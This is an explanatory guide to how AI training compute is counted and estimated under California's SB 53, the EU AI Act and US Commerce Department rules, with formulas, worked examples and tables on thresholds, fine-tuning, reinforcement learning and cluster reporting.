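Counting only part of the work behind a model can make it look much cheaper than it was. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that served as its teacher. If a law allowed the same omission, developers would have a reason to move as much work as possible into whatever the law exempted.

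Their first principle is therefore to count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including computation for teacher models, data preparation and versions it tried and dropped. They allow two exemptions.

One exception is for open resources that a developer gets free from others, such as a downloadable model or dataset. The compute behind these is often impossible to trace, and anyone else could use them. Regulators might still count the compute behind a resource that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the first half of the training out of its total.

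The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to skip safety work. Because developers could apply this exemption too broadly, they would have to justify each use of it in a report that others can audit.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines exclude all computation used for safety. The guidelines leave out safety testing, but they count training a model to refuse requests, because it updates the model's parameters. SB 53 counts "any" later fine-tuning, whatever its purpose.

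Casper and colleagues' other principles deal with how to count and where to set the thresholds:

- Developers may use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, for example when they use another company's closed model.
- They must itemise the total and explain their estimates and exemptions.
- Laws should have separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger duties.
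- Regulators should update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The case for two thresholds is that developers can trade spending on data against compute. They can pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but can take a great deal of compute. California and the EU use compute alone to decide which models their thresholds cover.

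The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, has recommended a much narrower count. According to Casper and colleagues, this count would cover only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. The Commission's rules fall between the two proposals. Like the Forum's proposal, they exclude failed experiments and calculations that a computer repeats to save memory, but they include the computation used to generate private data.

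A full count would be harder to apply because research at a large company often benefits several models at once. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are inevitable. Erben and colleagues prefer to include all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates unless a clear criterion excludes it. They also point out that any fixed definition encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

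### Fine-tuning another company's model under the state laws

The other ambiguity Curl identifies concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that fine-tunes one may or may not have to add the operations used to train the original to its own total.

Curl thinks SB 53 seems to require counting the compute used to train the original model when a company fine-tunes it. For example, Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and Qwen had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. With revenue above $500 million, it would have the full set of duties. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so Airbnb would have trouble finding out whether the law applied.

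This reading is based on the definition of a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer, which determines who has duties, adds the condition that "the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power for that model.

Suppose company A trains an open model with a trillion parameters, using 2 × 10^26 operations. Company B downloads it and fine-tunes all its parameters on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), using about 6 × 10^20 operations. B's version is a frontier model if the count is cumulative, because more than 2 × 10^26 operations went into it. But B itself has used only about 1/170,000 of the threshold, so on the most natural reading of SB 53, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

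One could argue for the opposite result, that B "used" A's operations by starting from A's parameters. The condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. But this reading would count A's computing as B's, even though A finished it before B began. It would also make the words "has used" nearly redundant, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would satisfy them. Curl's article does not discuss this condition.

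New York has the same condition. The Illinois wording also points to the person's own computing, though less clearly.

The interpretation that excludes Airbnb also excludes companies that Curl would like the law to cover, such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI. These companies build AI applications, and they could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities near the frontier with little oversight. Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. California's Department of Technology could recommend such a change, but the Legislature would have to make it.

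Companies that share the training of a model could also each stay below the threshold. If one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with the same amount, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies but has no similar rule for their compute. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

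### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, as the law firm Orrick notes in its guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

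The rule applies only to a company that is separate from the original provider and is not acting on its behalf. A provider's own later work counts as part of the same model, however little compute it takes.

The threshold is a fraction because modifying a large model takes more compute than modifying a small one with the same data. A fixed number would catch small changes to very large models and miss thorough changes to small ones.

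If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

If the original is not a systemic-risk model, a company that passes the one-third mark has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

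A modification might also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company added 3.1 × 10^24, the modification would use just over a third of the original compute and bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25. The section on modifiers does not cover this case, but under the annex, providers should include the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build on.

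The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### A worked example

Suppose a company downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own documents. At about six operations per parameter for each token, this takes:

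6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50,000 times what the company used for fine-tuning. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the fine-tuning would cost about $30 in chip time, and reaching the one-third mark about $1.5 million.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A company that fine-tunes all of a model's parameters reaches the threshold when it has used a third as many tokens as the original developer. Here that is five trillion tokens, far more text than an ordinary business has.

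The fallback figures can be much lower than the true one, but they make no difference to this company:

| What the company knows about the original | One-third mark | Compared with the company's 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 50,000 times more |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 79,000 times more |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 790 times more |

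None of the state laws would apply to the company either. Its own compute is less than one two-millionth of 10^26, and even the original model's compute is only about one-sixteenth of 10^26.

### Changes that take little or no training

Most ways businesses adapt a model involve no training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg arrange the methods from light to heavy. At the light end, a company writes careful instructions for the model, adjusts a setting such as how varied its answers are, or has it look up relevant company documents before it replies. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so they add nothing to its training compute. Fine-tuning comes next, and distillation is at the heavy end.

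Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that the one-third test may be inadequate for changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. Hacker and Holweg describe a hypothetical model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. A small dataset could be enough to cause this. They propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the modification creates or increases risks.

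The Commission's guidelines leave some room for such a check, since the condition is a significant change and the one-third figure is only an indication of one. The FAQ presents the figure more like a fixed line. A company that fine-tunes a model for a routine purpose can reasonably rely on the figure, but a company that deliberately removes a powerful model's safeguards has less reason to, even if it uses very little compute.

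Many businesses fine-tune a model through its developer's online service and never hold the parameters. The Commission then decides case by case whether the business or the original provider has modified the model, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. A business that only uploads training examples can therefore argue that it did not modify the model.

A business can also become a provider in the EU without training anything. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, regardless of how much compute the company used. The company therefore needs to check the model's licence.

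## How to estimate the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the size of the model by the amount of training data, or by multiplying the speed of its chips by the time they ran. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains both methods, which Epoch AI uses for its public database of AI models. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the same two formulas.

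### From the model and its data

For most language models, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total.

The backward pass determines how to reduce the error in that prediction. For each layer, the training software calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed. It uses the first result to adjust the parameters and the second to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, and the total is about 6. Adjusting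 the parameters adds very little arithmetic, because the software does it only once per large batch of tokens.

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The token count has to include every pass over the training data. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Counting the dataset only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

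The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a language model that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The omitted arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. About 5% of its training was on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed calculation. They recommend the simple formula in most cases, but a more detailed one if most of the training texts are longer than about 100,000 tokens.

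The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula would change it by slightly more than that. The difference is very unlikely to affect the model's legal status, because the total is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26 with either method.

Two other cases need a different multiplier or method:

- **Frozen parameters.** Many companies fine-tune a model by leaving its own parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. The software can then skip one of the two calculations in the backward pass, so each frozen parameter takes about 4 operations per token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 100 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with 4.2 × 10^19 for training all its parameters.
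- **Image models.** Some of these use the same parameters many times on different parts of a picture, so the formula gives too low a figure. Their developers can count the connections in the model, or use the hardware method.

### From the chips and the time

The second formula needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × maximum speed × utilisation × seconds

The maximum speed is the manufacturer's figure, in FLOP/s, for the number format used in training. For an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers, it is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves.

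Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used 2,048 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

2,048 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, because one H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour.

Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the formula. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the method behind its database, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models. A company training its first large model can probably expect utilisation near the lower end of these ranges.

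A developer can calculate utilisation from training speed. In the example, the model processes 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 1.93 million a second. At 6 × 70 billion operations per token, that is 8.1 × 10^17 operations a second, or 40% of the cluster's maximum of 2.03 × 10^18.

This calculation already uses the first formula, so the two estimates are not independent if a developer measures utilisation this way. Comparing them can still reveal a wrong token count or missing hours, but not a wrong parameter count, which would affect both equally.

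A company that knows only its GPU-hours can start by assuming 100% utilisation. No real run achieves that, so the estimate will be too high. If it is still below a threshold, the company doesn't need a better estimate.

| Threshold | H100-hours needed at 100% utilisation | H100-hours needed at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 28,000 | 70,000 |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 7 million |
| 10^26 | 28 million | 70 million |

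These figures assume 16-bit numbers, and that the company used those chips for all the computation that counts toward the threshold. If it paid another company to generate training data with that company's model, it has to add that computation separately.

### Why published GPU-hours can mislead

Two developers could train identical models on the same data and report very different GPU-hours. The 70-billion-parameter run would take about 2.9 million H100-hours at 60% utilisation and about 8.8 million at 20%, but the training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

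If a developer reported 7 million H100-hours for such a model, the calculated utilisation would be about 25%. The true figure could be higher if the reported hours included work outside the main run, such as tests, restarts after crashes or later fine-tuning. Someone who assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 10^25 FLOP and might conclude that the model had reached the EU's threshold.

The two estimates can differ widely, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. The developer of a language model with one billion parameters reported 370,000 H100-hours, from which the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. To reach the same total, the first formula would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex.

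The Commission does not give this model's token count. If it was 36 trillion, the highest among the other examples, the first formula would give about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and utilisation would have been about 16%. The assumed 50% was probably much too high, or the reported hours included other work, such as running a larger teacher model. The model would be above 10^23 on either estimate, but an error of this size could easily change whether a model closer to the threshold is above it.

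An estimate from GPU-hours comes much closer to the developer's own figure when the developer also publishes its utilisation. EngGPT2's pre-training took 235,000 A100-hours at 21% utilisation, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developer gives a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP for all stages of training.

### Mistakes that change the answer

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The formula should include only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters. Developers often advertise the total, which can be many times larger.

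Take a model with one trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

- with total parameters: 6 × 10^12 × (15.5 × 10^12) = 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- with active parameters: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The first result is 31 times too high. It puts the model far above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and just below the American one, although training used less than a third of the compute in the EU threshold. The hardware method avoids this mistake because the chips only perform calculations for active parameters.

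Some chips can run about twice as fast if half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, and manufacturers may quote this "sparse" speed alongside the ordinary one. Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute treats the sparse speed as relevant only to running a finished model, not to training it. Using it for the 4.4 million GPU-hours above would double the estimate to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer might notify the Commission unnecessarily.

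The right chip speed to use in the calculation also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but uses the 16-bit speed could therefore report only about half of its true total.

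Confusing FLOP, a total, with FLOP/s, a speed, produces much larger errors. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 2,048 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 143 days. Someone who compared its maximum speed, about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, with 10^25 might wrongly conclude that the training run was far below that total. Some papers give compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

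Software tools that count operations can be wrong too. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip carries out both in a single instruction. Chip makers count them as two, and the factor of 6 is based on the same count, so a developer using such a tool has to double its result. Epoch AI also found that most of the tools it tried gave wrong figures for the backward pass.

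A hardware estimate may include calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, but the Commission leaves these repeats out. Repeating the whole forward pass once would raise the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter for each training token, which would raise the estimate by a third.

### Estimating reinforcement learning

When a model writes an answer during reinforcement learning, it needs only forward passes, so writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training on the answer takes the usual 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, counts the two parts separately:

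compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens used for training

"Tokens generated" includes the tokens in the questions given to the model and in all its answers, even those the developer later discards. For a mixture-of-experts model, "parameters" again means active parameters.

Many developers also run the answers through a frozen earlier copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. This adds 2 operations per parameter for each token checked. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore count 10 operations per parameter for each token, or 8 without the frozen copy. These figures assume the model trains on every token it generates.

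Developers may discard most of the answers a model generates. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each question and is trained on the differences in their rewards. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the software drops the group because there is nothing to learn from it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained an agent with about 8 billion parameters, using 89% of the operations to generate text and 11% for training. These shares imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on.

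Leaving out the compute used to generate answers can put an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 400 million answers averaging 10,000 tokens each, or 4 trillion tokens in total. The developer trains on a quarter of those tokens.

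| Step | Operations per parameter per token | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate all answers | 2 | 4 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Check the kept answers with a frozen copy | 2 | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| Train on the kept answers | 6 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The model's total compute is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer counted only the training step, it would get 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

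Older rules of thumb for how much compute training uses after pre-training are no longer reliable. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used a significant portion of its compute on training for reasoning.

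Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may rise further as budgets grow. Shen and colleagues trained small language models to play chess and looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. Their largest model had only one billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for large commercial models.

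The hardware method is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because chips that generate text run further below their maximum speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These are assumptions, not measurements, and the difference between the two reinforcement learning ranges shows how little outsiders know about utilisation. For one million H100-hours of reinforcement learning, 40% utilisation would give 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and 10% would give 3.6 × 10^23. A developer that has recorded its token counts can avoid this problem by using the first method.

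The generation formula also works for synthetic data, where the law counts the compute used to generate it. Generating one trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that buys the data from a company with a closed model won't know the parameter count, but Casper and colleagues suggest that it can estimate the compute using the market price of compute.

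### How far apart the estimates can be

Neither method gives an exact count. Erben and colleagues note that chip drivers and the software that prepares a program for the chip can change the number of operations. Among 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's data, the two methods typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. In an earlier comparison of a few models, Epoch AI found no difference larger than a factor of 1.7.

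Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and data when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess hardware utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works for unusual training methods, and does not require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. A developer estimating its own total has the information to use both methods.

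Erben and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure, which is closer to the lower estimate than to the higher one. If the first method gives 6.3 × 10^24 and the second gives 8.8 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is about 7.3 × 10^24. The harmonic mean is reasonable for a public database or a statistical comparison. A developer close to a threshold would do better to find out why the estimates differ, and to rely on the higher one until then.

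Outsiders' estimates of other companies' models can be much less accurate. Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence levels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

- "confident": within a factor of 3
- "likely": within a factor of 10
- "speculative": within a factor of about 31

If Epoch AI marks an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as "likely", the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes both the EU and American thresholds. When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. A business that needs to know the training compute of a model it has downloaded should check which kind of estimate it is using.

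### What the EU accepts, and how much room to leave

Providers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin partly because providers must estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. If they have to notify the Commission, they report the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they estimated it.

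The 30% margin of error is a standard of accuracy and does not raise the threshold. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify, even though the true figure might be below 10^25. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify yet, but a 30% error could put the true figure at 1.17 × 10^25. California's SB 53 sets no estimation method or margin of error, so a developer there has even more reason to leave some room below the threshold.

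The margin for error depends on the quality of the estimate. If the developer has recorded its token counts and measured its utilisation, 30% is sensible. If it has guessed utilisation or an important token count, a factor of two is safer, because the two methods can give very different estimates.

| Threshold | Highest comfortable estimate with good records | Highest comfortable estimate with a guessed input |
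|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP puts the 70-billion-parameter run comfortably below the EU's systemic-risk threshold if the developer has good records. Without them, the developer should find better figures before relying on the estimate. The developer also has to leave room under the threshold for any training it plans later, since that compute adds to the same total.

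### Records to keep

A developer can collect most of the information it needs while training is under way, but may find it hard to reconstruct afterwards. The list below draws on the documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend, with additions for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. For each stage of training, the developer should record:

- the model's total and active parameters, and which of them were frozen
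- the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and the typical length of the texts
- the type and number of chips, the number format and the hours used
- the measured utilisation and how the developer calculated it
- for reinforcement learning, the tokens generated, checked and used for training, as separate figures
- for synthetic data, the model that wrote it and the number of tokens written, including discarded ones
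- anything left out of the total, with the reason

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run from large developers instead of a log for every chip, because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They also warn that software cannot measure utilisation separately for two jobs that share a chip. A developer that wants to exclude one of those jobs from its count should run it on separate chips.

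A running total after each stage is also useful, because it shows how much more training the developer can do before reaching a threshold. A company that only fine-tunes a model occasionally can manage with a single page listing the model's name, the number of tokens and the result of the first formula.

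## Owning or renting computing power

Laws on model developers do not reach a company that owns a hundred thousand AI chips but trains no models. Under a rule on hardware, a firm's duties depend on how fast its machines could run, whatever it uses them for.

A developer that trains on 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10^26 operations in about 146 days, yet its cluster has only a fifth of the speed at which the United States once proposed to require reporting.

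### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

Besides its rule for models, the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Owners had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a cluster counted if it met all of these:

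- its machines stood in a single data centre
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI

The networking condition separates a cluster from a collection of chips. Chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, so thousands of machines on slow connections are of little use for it. The machines could be "transitively" connected, meaning that two counted as linked if they could reach each other through others.

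Because the test used the theoretical maximum, utilisation made no difference, and an idle cluster counted as much as a busy one. For H100s at their ordinary 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, the sum is:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The order did not name a number format, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| H100 speed used in the sum | TeraFLOP/s | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
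| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 25,300 |

An owner of 60,000 H100s would fall well below the threshold if the chips' speed were measured with 16-bit numbers, but above it with 8-bit numbers. Developers do train models with 8-bit numbers, so a cautious owner would have used the 8-bit speed for this calculation. Reaching the threshold takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 runs at about 2,250 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so about 44,000 of them would be enough.

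Any of these totals is far beyond the reach of an ordinary business. A server with eight H100s has about 1/12,600 of the required speed at 16-bit precision. Renting the 101,000 H100s needed to reach that speed would cost about $180,000 an hour at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per GPU per hour. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

The largest AI sites are well past this size and would meet the test at either precision. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 101,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling. The largest sites operating in 2026 use several times that much power for their computing equipment, and newer chips perform more operations per watt.

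### Commerce's proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls and surveys of defence-related industries, proposed a rule to carry out the order. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) applied the rule to any "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen or permanent resident, any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres could qualify too. The rule had no revenue test, so only the technical thresholds excluded small organisations.

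A covered person would have had to notify the bureau by email in any quarter when it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster above the hardware threshold

The bureau would then have sent the firm questions and given it 30 days to answer. After a notification, a firm with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven consecutive quarters.

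The topics the proposal listed for these questions mostly concerned models: training plans, who held the model weights, security and safety test results. A firm that owned a large cluster but developed no models would have had little to say about them. The list did not mention a cluster's location or speed, although the order had required both. The bureau could still have asked about them because the list was open-ended.

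The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A cluster built entirely on 200-gigabit links would have met the order's networking threshold but not the proposal's. The proposal also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two neighbouring buildings with a fast enough connection might have counted as one cluster.

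Commerce also settled part of the calculation. It excluded sparse speeds, which rules out the last row of the table, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do. It still did not specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could mean either 50,500 or 101,000 chips.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though it could also raise the thresholds.

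The text did not mention renting. If a business rents part of a cloud company's cluster, the cloud company possesses the machines, so the natural reading is that only the cloud company would have reported them. A long lease of an entire data centre is less clear, because the tenant might well count as coming into possession of it. Either way, a customer that used the machines for a training run above 10^26 operations would have had to report the run.

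### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys. As of July 20, 2026, part 702 still ended at section 702.6, according to *Title 15* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. An export rule that the bureau issued in November 2026 amends ten parts of Title 15, but not part 702.

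Even without the order, Commerce can require companies it selects to answer surveys under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Before it proposed the quarterly reports, it had collected much the same information through a survey sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses this power to survey other industries. A company with a very large cluster could therefore receive a questionnaire, but it has no ongoing duty to report unless asked.

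### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Cloud companies can see who rents large numbers of chips, so governments have also considered making them check their customers. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of their foreign customers. These providers rent out basic computing resources, such as processors and storage, on which customers run their own software.

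Providers and their foreign resellers would have needed written programmes to collect, check and keep identifying information. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared this to the "know your customer" checks that other industries already do. The proposal would also have let the government restrict access to US cloud services for people who use them in cyberattacks.

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would also have had to report any transaction it knew could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately not looking. The scheme would not have covered customers in the United States unless they were foreign persons.

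The identity checks rest on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation of the 2023 order did not remove their whole legal basis. But in March 2025 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed, and there is no sign that Commerce has adopted it since.

California came closer to imposing such duties. Senate Bill 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. Its definition used the same 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second as the federal order. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

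- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly the machines the customer was using to train or run models

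These checks would have applied to both American and foreign customers, unlike those in the federal proposal. Nearly all customers would have avoided them because they use too little compute. A business that rents a few dozen chips for fine-tuning uses far less than it would need to train a model covered by the bill. SB 53 has no duties for cloud companies.

### The export rule of November 2026

One US rule on access to computing power took effect before the end of 2026. The Commerce Department had previously held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion in 2009, which Commerce reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

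The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that opening. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the parties know that an overseas data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that Commerce issued in January 2025 and never enforced.

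"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under US export rules, a chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its score is the same in 8-bit format because it runs twice as fast, so this measure avoids the ambiguity in the cluster test.

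12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A medium-sized company could rent 760 H100s for about $33,000 a day. That is less than 1% of the 101,000 chips in the cluster test. Splitting chips between sites may not keep a company below the threshold, because the threshold also applies across data centres networked to work as one.

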